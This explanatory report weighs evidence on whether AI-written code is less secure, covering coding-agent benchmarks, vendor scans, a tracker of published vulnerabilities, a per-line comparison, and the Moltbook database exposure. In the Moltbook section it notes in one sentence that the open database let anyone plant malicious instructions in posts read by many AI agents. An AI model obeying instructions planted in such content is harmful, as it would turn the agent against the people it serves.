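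Different definitions probably explain part of the conflict. CodeRabbit counts misconfigurations, incorrect dependencies and flawed control flow as logic errors. Apiiro lists dependencies and cloud misconfigurations among its security findings, and it may count some broken permission checks as architectural flaws. The two reports also examined different code. CodeRabbit sampled public projects, while Apiiro studied corporate developers, whose tests may catch many simple errors before anyone commits the code. Without a shared definition and a count of errors per line of code, these reports can't show whether AI makes logic errors more or less common.

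### Agents building features and whole applications

Neither company tested whether anyone could exploit the problems it counted. Controlled tests of coding agents come closer to testing this, but they are somewhat less realistic.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes its tasks from real mistakes in open-source Python projects. For each task, the researchers found a commit that fixed a known vulnerability, went back to the version before the fix, and removed the whole feature. They then asked an agent to write the feature again from a description that did not mention the flaw. The agent could run its code and revise it. One set of tests checked whether the result worked, and another checked whether it avoided the original vulnerability. The benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 tasks covering 79 types of weakness.

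SWE-agent using Claude 4 Sonnet produced the most working solutions, completing 57% of the tasks, but its solutions were both working and secure for only 11.8% of them. About four in five of its working solutions failed the security tests. One of these was for the password check in Django, a popular web framework. Django's secure version does some dummy work when an account has no usable password, so that the response takes about as long as usual. The agent's version returned immediately in that case, so an attacker could time the responses to learn which usernames exist. The code gave the right answer every time, so it would have passed an ordinary functional test.

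Telling the agent which type of weakness to avoid helped only a little. The share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 11.8% to 15.1%, and the share that worked, whether secure or not, fell slightly to 55.4%.

These results show that agents can repeat subtle human mistakes even when they can test their work. They can't show that agents are worse than people, because Zhao and colleagues kept a task only if the original human version worked but failed the security tests. The human score on this benchmark is therefore automatically zero. The models also date from 2025, and later agents may do much better.

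Xint's *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code* (2026) covers newer models. Xint, a platform that searches software for vulnerabilities, scanned 27 small applications that three Anthropic and two OpenAI models built from scratch. Some were link shorteners built from a careful specification, and others were message boards built from a casual request. Xint also scanned one large application, Gnuboard7, an established message-board system that AI had rewritten to make it more secure.

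Xint reduced 8,827 raw detections to 513 distinct findings and then 434 that it considered verified. Gnuboard7 accounted for 238 of those. The other 196 average about seven per small application, which is a better guide to a newly built app than the average of 15.5 across all 28 applications.

The most common problem was resource exhaustion, with 93 findings. A typical case is a page that lets one visitor overload the server by requesting an unlimited number of records. Missing or faulty permission checks came next, with 88. They became more common as the software grew, from 11% of findings in the small applications to 28% in Gnuboard7. Xint suggests that a model can easily check whether a user owns a post, but is likely to miss a few places when a rule has to hold across hundreds of entry points. Of the 23 critical findings in the small applications, 11 involved exposed secrets, such as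 a default key that lets an attacker forge a login session.

Xint's researchers expected many injection flaws but found few. The models usually chose safe database queries without being told to, which fits their high pass rates for SQL injection in Veracode's benchmark. Cross-site scripting was also rare in the small applications, even though models usually fail Veracode's tests for it. This may be because a model building a whole application benefits from a web framework's built-in protection, which it would not get when completing a single function.

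Xint gives conflicting accounts of how thoroughly it verified these flaws. Its download page describes every finding as "proven exploitable", but the report's caveats say the findings are "not exploit-proven", because the researchers checked them against the source code and did not run them as live attacks. The caveats also say that about 4% of findings were dropped for both groups, but Xint's own counts imply 6% for Gnuboard7 and 25% for the small applications. Xint acknowledges that it tested no human-written applications for comparison.

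The security company Tenzai ran a similar test with more human checking. Five agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, each built the same three web applications from prompts that did not mention security. According to a talk abstract for AppSec Day Israel (2026), Tenzai used static analysis and attacks by AI hacking agents, and people verified every finding. The abstract reports 70 vulnerabilities in the 15 applications, and SecurityWeek reported 69 in January 2026, an average of fewer than five per application in either case. SecurityWeek also reports that the agents generally avoided flaws where good practice is well established, much as Xint found.

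### Published vulnerabilities traced to AI

*Vibe Security Radar*, a tracker from Georgia Tech's SSLab, instead starts from vulnerabilities that are already public. It listed 78 cases linked to AI-written code between 1 May 2025 and 24 March 2026. Most have a CVE number, which identifies a specific published vulnerability.

According to Georgia Tech SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar*, the software finds the commit that fixed each published vulnerability and traces the repaired lines back to the commit that introduced the problem. It then checks that earlier commit for signs of an AI tool, such as a co-author tag or a bot's email address. If it finds any, it uses a language model to examine the code and assess whether the commit caused the vulnerability.

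This is stronger evidence of harm than a scanner's finding, because somebody has already found and fixed a security problem in released software. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* describes an earlier total of 74 cases, 14 of critical severity and 25 of high severity. They include command injection and ways around a login. The tracker does not record whether anyone used them in an attack.

The 78 cases can't be used to calculate AI's share of all vulnerabilities. They equal 0.17% of the 46,831 advisories that the researchers scanned, but only 24% of those advisories had a fix to trace, and even among those, the method misses AI code that carries no signature. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao, who works on the tracker, called the cases a lower bound and said that the remaining advisories should not be assumed to concern human-written code.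 His example was OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent with more than 300 security advisories. It appears to be heavily vibe-coded, but most of the AI traces are gone, and the researchers could confirm only about 20 cases.

OpenClaw also makes the trend harder to interpret. The tracker recorded six cases in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, but OpenClaw alone makes up roughly a quarter of the 74 cases and half of the ten most recent entries in late March. Wider use of AI tools would also raise the count, as would more tools signing their commits. The tracker shows that AI-written code has put real vulnerabilities into published software, but not that it does so more often than human code.

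### A comparison per line

The most useful data for that comparison come from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from more than 700 public repositories. The repositories' developers had installed a tool that records which lines the agent wrote. The researchers ran the static analysis tool Semgrep on the code before and after each commit and counted the findings that appeared or disappeared in the changed files. They divided the sessions into three groups: "vibe coding" sessions, in which the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed lines; collaborative sessions, in which it wrote some of them; and human-only sessions, in which it wrote none.

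| Findings per 1,000 added lines | Introduced | Fixed | Net increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibe coding | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| Collaborative | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Human-only | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The net column is the difference between the other two. Vibe-coded commits introduced about 3.8 times as many findings per line as human-only ones. Collaborative commits introduced slightly more than human-only commits but also fixed more, so their net rates are almost the same. Even the highest rate is only about one finding per 2,100 lines. Baumann and colleagues call these findings vulnerabilities, but Semgrep can't establish that an attacker could exploit them.

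Letting an agent write the code did not necessarily cause the fourfold gap. Developers chose when to vibe code, and they may have done so more often for new web applications, where Semgrep has more to find, than for documentation or small repairs. The study also defines "vibe coding" only by who wrote the lines, not by whether anyone read them. In every group, users objected to or corrected the agent's work after roughly 46% of prompts.

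The human baseline also has problems. Developers in human-only sessions still used an agent, for example to explain code or help with debugging. The overall rate of introduced findings, 0.13, is also surprisingly close to the human-only rate. If the overall rate pools all lines of code, vibe-coded commits can account for only a few percent of those lines, even though vibe coding made up 41% of sessions. The human-only commits must then be very large, and some may consist of copied or automatically generated files in which a security scanner finds little to flag. Such files would lower the human rate and exaggerate the gap.

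The sample is also unusual because it covers early adopters working in public, and about 16% of the sessions come from the repository of the company that makes the recording tool. Corporate code could give different results.

Still, this is better evidence than the counts from Apiiro and CodeRabbit, because it uses the same scanner on every group and adjusts for the amount of code. It suggests that the amount of human involvement matters more than whether a developer uses AI. The small difference between collaborative and human-only code is similar to the one in Sandoval and colleagues' experiment with students, though the assisted group did worse in Perry and colleagues' study. None of these comparisons shows that AI-written code is safer overall than human code, and the evidence that it is less safe is strongest where the agent writes nearly everything.

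## Do the findings show that unreviewed agent code is unsafe in production?

The findings are a good reason not to release agent code that nobody has checked in any way. They do not show that a person must read every line, since none of the studies compared live systems built from read and unread agent code. Getting from "models often write this flaw" to "do not ship agent code unread" takes five premises:

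1. Language models often write code with known flaws.
2. Coding agents, which can test and revise their work, leave many of those flaws in.
3. Automated checks miss too many of the flaws that remain.
4. Human readers catch enough of the rest to justify their time.
5. The flaws that get through are open to attack, and the damage costs more than the review.

CSET's and Veracode's tests support only the first. Security professionals disagree most about how much human reading adds to automated checks.

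### What security professionals recommend

Chris Wysopal, Veracode's co-founder, wants companies to treat AI-generated code like any other unreviewed code. In Veracode's July 2026 press release, he tells them to "scan it, fix it, and never ship it blind". This advice rules out shipping unchecked code, but software could do the checking. The release recommends only tools: automated repair, security rules built into agents' workflows, and two kinds of screening for outside packages.

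In IT Brew's *AI is fixing coding typos, but creating ‘timebombs’*, Quentin Rhoads-Herrera, vice president of security services at Stratascale, calls human review of all the code "still very critical". Underhill (2026), in *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security*, instead favors human review for high-risk code and automated checks throughout the release process.

In October 2026, Wysopal published *Why AI coding is widening the software security gap*. Ten days later, Veracode reported that its average failure rate had fallen from 44% to 38%. The total number of flaws could still be growing, because at those rates models would write more flaws overall if the amount of relevant code grew by more than about 16%.

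### Raw models and agents

Veracode acknowledges in its July press release that it tested only raw models, but in the next sentence it concludes that developers who choose coding-specialised models are "shipping vulnerable code at the same rate as everyone else". The test can't support a claim about shipped code because, as The Next Web pointed out, it measures what models generate, and a real development process adds further layers of defence.

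An agent given Veracode's SQL task could write the unsafe query, run a scanner, read the finding and switch to a parameterised query. That only works if the agent has a scanner and runs it, and if the scanner has a rule for the flaw. Ordinary functional tests wouldn't reveal the flaw.

The studies of agents suggest that the second premise holds in a weaker form. In the SusVibes benchmark, agents could run their code, but most working solutions still failed the security tests. In the whole applications that Xint scanned, missing permission checks were a bigger problem than textbook flaws such as SQL injection.

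Sohail Iqbal, Veracode's own chief information security officer, says AI code has a vulnerability density similar to that of human-written code, according to SecuritySenses' *Cyber Sessions with Sohail Iqbal, CISO at Veracode* (2026). If so, the main reason to worry is the volume of code. His view fits the Stanford data on code that people and agents wrote together, but not the data on code that agents wrote almost alone.

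In *AI-Generated Code Is Still Insecure (and Getting Faster)*, Trent (2026) gives a very different figure, writing that secondary analyses of Veracode data put the vulnerability density of AI code at roughly 2.7 times that of human code. This seems to be CodeRabbit's maximum for one type of flaw, which is unrelated to Veracode's test.

### Finding flaws and avoiding them

Models have become better at tracing data through a program than Veracode expected in its 2025 report, which considered them unlikely ever to do it well enough to know which inputs are dangerous. Trent describes an analysis by Google's threat intelligence group of vulnerabilities disclosed between January and August 2026. Of those that Google judged AI had probably discovered, 50% let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Google attributes this partly to researchers using agents to examine critical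 systems, and partly to models' ability to follow multi-step paths and find logic flaws that traditional static analysis misses.

According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the UK's AI Security Institute has reported that two AI models solved its hardest hacking exercise, which contained no deliberately planted flaw.

A model that can find a flaw may still write it, because the two tasks are very different. A bug-hunting agent is told to look for security problems, often has the whole program in front of it, and can confirm a suspicion by trying the attack. It can succeed after many failed attempts. A model asked for a new feature has to avoid every flaw, while the person who asked may only check that the feature works. Rhoads-Herrera says nearly everything he has coded with AI as a hobby contains vulnerabilities, because the model gives him working code that does exactly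 what he asked, without accounting for best practice.

The same skill makes a separate security review by a model more promising. Trent objects that the models that write code review it poorly unless they get explicit, framework-specific guidance and someone independently verifies the result. He gives no measurements, and the Google figures in the same post suggest that models with clear directions can review code very well. The SusVibes researchers found that naming the weakness in advance barely helped, but they tested a 2025 model and gave the hint to the agent writing the code, not to a separate reviewer.

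### Can automated checks replace a reader?

Itay Nussbaum, a product manager at Apiiro, told IT Brew that very large pull requests are hard to review properly for security. Since AI users tend to submit larger pull requests, he recommends automating security reviews.

Trent makes the fullest case for this. He argues that pull-request review suits the amount of code that people write, and that AI code often looks plausible and passes its tests while hiding a missing permission check. He would make all AI-assisted code pass a series of automated gates before release, including security instructions for the model, a list of approved packages, and static analysis that blocks the release when it reports a serious problem. He doesn't argue for abolishing human review, only against using it as the main control. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Nearly all security bosses are worried about AI safety* that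 a third of security chiefs still rely on manual code review before launch.

Invented software packages, whose names attackers can register, are a good example for Trent's side. He cites a 2025 study by Spracklen and colleagues, who tested 16 models and found that about 20% of the packages the models recommended did not exist. When the researchers repeated prompts, 43% of the fake names came back every time. A human reader could easily overlook a plausible fake name, but a list of approved packages always blocks it.

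Permissions are harder to automate. A scanner may detect that a page has no permission check, but it can't determine which employees should see which records. Veracode's *AI, Application Security, and the Illusion of Control* makes a similar point about language models, which leave out access checks because they lack the customer's authorisation rules. Somebody who understands the business has to state the rule, and an automated test can then enforce it.

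This supports Rhoads-Herrera's call for people to stay involved, but not necessarily his call to review all the code. Trent notes that line-by-line review also misses permission flaws, because spotting them requires understanding the wider design. Underhill's advice to focus on high-risk code seems more practical, if the company can identify that code.

Human approval can also be weaker protection than it appears. The same Veracode article describes developers under deadline pressure who accept working code they don't fully understand, and who get less practice at spotting problems because AI drafts the code. *Vibe Coding and the AI Security Governance Gap*, from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, warns that people outside engineering teams now build applications that may never get a security review. Without automated checks, those applications would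 often go unchecked.

### How many flaws reach production?

A simple calculation shows how these layers combine. Suppose a company's agents make 1,000 risky coding choices, such as how to build a database query, and get 38% of them wrong, which is Veracode's latest average failure rate for raw models. A scanner catches 70% of the flaws, and a human reviewer catches half of the rest. All the numbers except the 38% are invented. The second column shows what happens if output quadruples while the reviewer's hours stay the same.

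| Invented example | Original output | Four times the output |
|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Flaws written | 380 | 1,520 |
| Flaws left after the scanner | 114 | 456 |
| Flaws left after human review | 57 | 399 |

At the original volume, the two checks reduce 380 flaws to 57. After the increase, the scanner still covers all the code, but the reviewer only has time for a quarter of it. That quarter contains 114 of the flaws the scanner missed, and the reviewer catches 57 of them. The other 399 ship, which is more than the 380 that would have shipped at the old volume with no checks.

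To get back to 57 without more review time, the company would need a scanner that catches about 96% of flaws. Even if the reviewer could target the quarter of the code that contains 80% of the remaining flaws, about 274 would still ship.

The example generously assumes that the company fixes every flaw it finds. In a survey by the security company Checkmarx, reported by SC Magazine UK, 75% of firms admitted that they sometimes or frequently deploy code they know is vulnerable. If the company fixed only half of the scanner's findings, it would ship 190 flaws at the original volume, including 133 it already knew about. Iqbal likewise considers repair a bigger problem than detection.

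It also assumes that the reviewer is as good at catching the flaws the scanner missed as at catching any others. If those flaws are also hard for people to find, and the reviewer catches only a fifth of them, 91 would ship instead of 57. All these figures count weaknesses, not vulnerabilities.

### Cheaper attacks

Many flaws used to survive because skilled attackers' time is expensive, and a small company's booking system was rarely worth a day of it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now sees this protection weakening. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes the agency's November warning about attackers who combine automated hacking tools with cheap, capable AI models. These tools search exhaustively and cost little to run. The NCSC says they can find in minutes a forgotten key or an unprotected API (an interface through which programs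 request data) that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

This raises the expected harm from each flaw that ships, whether a person or an AI wrote it. But the NCSC also says that the attackers are not exploiting new kinds of weakness, that their current tools are noisy and easy to detect, and that good security practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen. Its warning is therefore a clearer argument for basic checks on all code than for having people read every line of AI-written code.

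Defenders benefit from AI as well. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes NCSC chief executive Richard Horne as saying that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. Companies still have to install such patches, and attackers may be the only people looking for flaws in a small vibe-coded application. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature.

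### The Moltbook database

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is a well-documented case of vibe-coded software that went live with a serious vulnerability. Its founder said publicly that he "didn't write a single line of code" for it. On 31 January 2026 the cloud security company Wiz told him that anyone on the internet could read and change the site's entire database.

Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that its researchers opened the website as ordinary visitors and looked through the code that it sends to every browser. Within minutes they found a key to the site's database. Supabase, the service that hosted the database, allows this kind of key to be public because it relies on Row Level Security, a set of rules in the database that determine which records each visitor may read or change. Moltbook had no such rules, so the public key gave everyone the powers of an administrator.

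The database held 1.5 million login tokens for agents, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained passwords to other services. Anyone with the key could take over any agent's account, or rewrite posts to plant malicious instructions for the thousands of AI agents that read the site. Moltbook closed the hole in about three hours, after several attempts. Wiz could still edit posts after the first fix.

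CSET's and Veracode's tests would not have caught this flaw, because neither checks who may read a database. Xint's scans of whole applications found many missing permission checks, which are a related kind of flaw.

A person reading the code might also have missed the flaw, because it was a missing setting rather than a bad line of code. A reviewer who knew Supabase would have asked whether Row Level Security was on. An automated test could also have caught the flaw by requesting private records as an unauthorized user and checking that the database refused. Wiz recommends careful human review of configuration and AI assistants that turn on Row Level Security by default.

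Moltbook shows how bad the result can be when nobody checks the code, but one famous failure isn't enough to estimate how often vibe-coded sites have similar security holes. Wiz says it often finds exposed keys in vibe-coded applications, but it gives no rate.

### Official advice

The NCSC has criticised current practice without opposing AI coding. In March 2026, Computer Weekly's *Cyber pros must grasp the vibe coding nettle, says NCSC chief* reported the agency's view that vibe coding poses "an intolerable risk for many organisations as things stand". That month, Horne told the RSA security conference that the industry should quickly develop safeguards so that AI coding becomes "a net positive for security", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference*. He wants toolmakers to design and train their tools from the outset not to introduce vulnerabilities, which gives them much of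 the responsibility, as CSET also recommended.

In the item on vibe coding in its 2025 Top 10, OWASP advises developers to read and fully understand all the code they submit, even if AI wrote it, and to check it with security tools. This is close to Rhoads-Herrera's position and has the same problem of volume. A developer who follows the advice can't merge code faster than she can understand it, so she loses much of the speed that makes agents attractive.

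The NCSC's advice of 1 December 2026 covers what to do after software is released. KBY Technologies summarises it as exposing less to the internet and installing patches within hours. For agent code, limiting exposure may be the easiest protection. An unreviewed reporting tool that only five employees can reach is a much smaller risk than the same code on a public website.

### Who sells the remedy

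Most of the companies behind these reports sell what they recommend. Veracode's July press release advises customers to use Veracode Fix, its automated repair product. Apiiro sells software that finds the design flaws it warns about, and CodeRabbit sells automated code review. Pieter Danhieux runs Secure Code Warrior, which trains developers in secure coding. He says in Computer Weekly's *Secure Code Warrior CEO on surviving the AI ‘vulnerability apocalypse’* that AI can't yet write code that is both secure and high-quality. That claim is too strong, because models sometimes wrote correct, secure code even in Kabanov's demanding test.

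The vendors' commercial interests don't refute the findings. CSET and the university researchers, who have no scanner to sell, also found security flaws in AI-written code. Those interests are easier to see in how the vendors present their results, as in Apiiro's tenfold headline, CodeRabbit's "up to 2.74×" and Veracode's claim about half a codebase.

Commercial interests may also influence the debate about human review. A company that sells scanners gains when customers automate their checks, so Veracode's and Apiiro's preference for automation deserves as much scrutiny as their warnings. The method is the most useful thing to examine. For example, without an error rate for Veracode's scanner, outsiders have to take the accuracy of the company's headline figure on trust.
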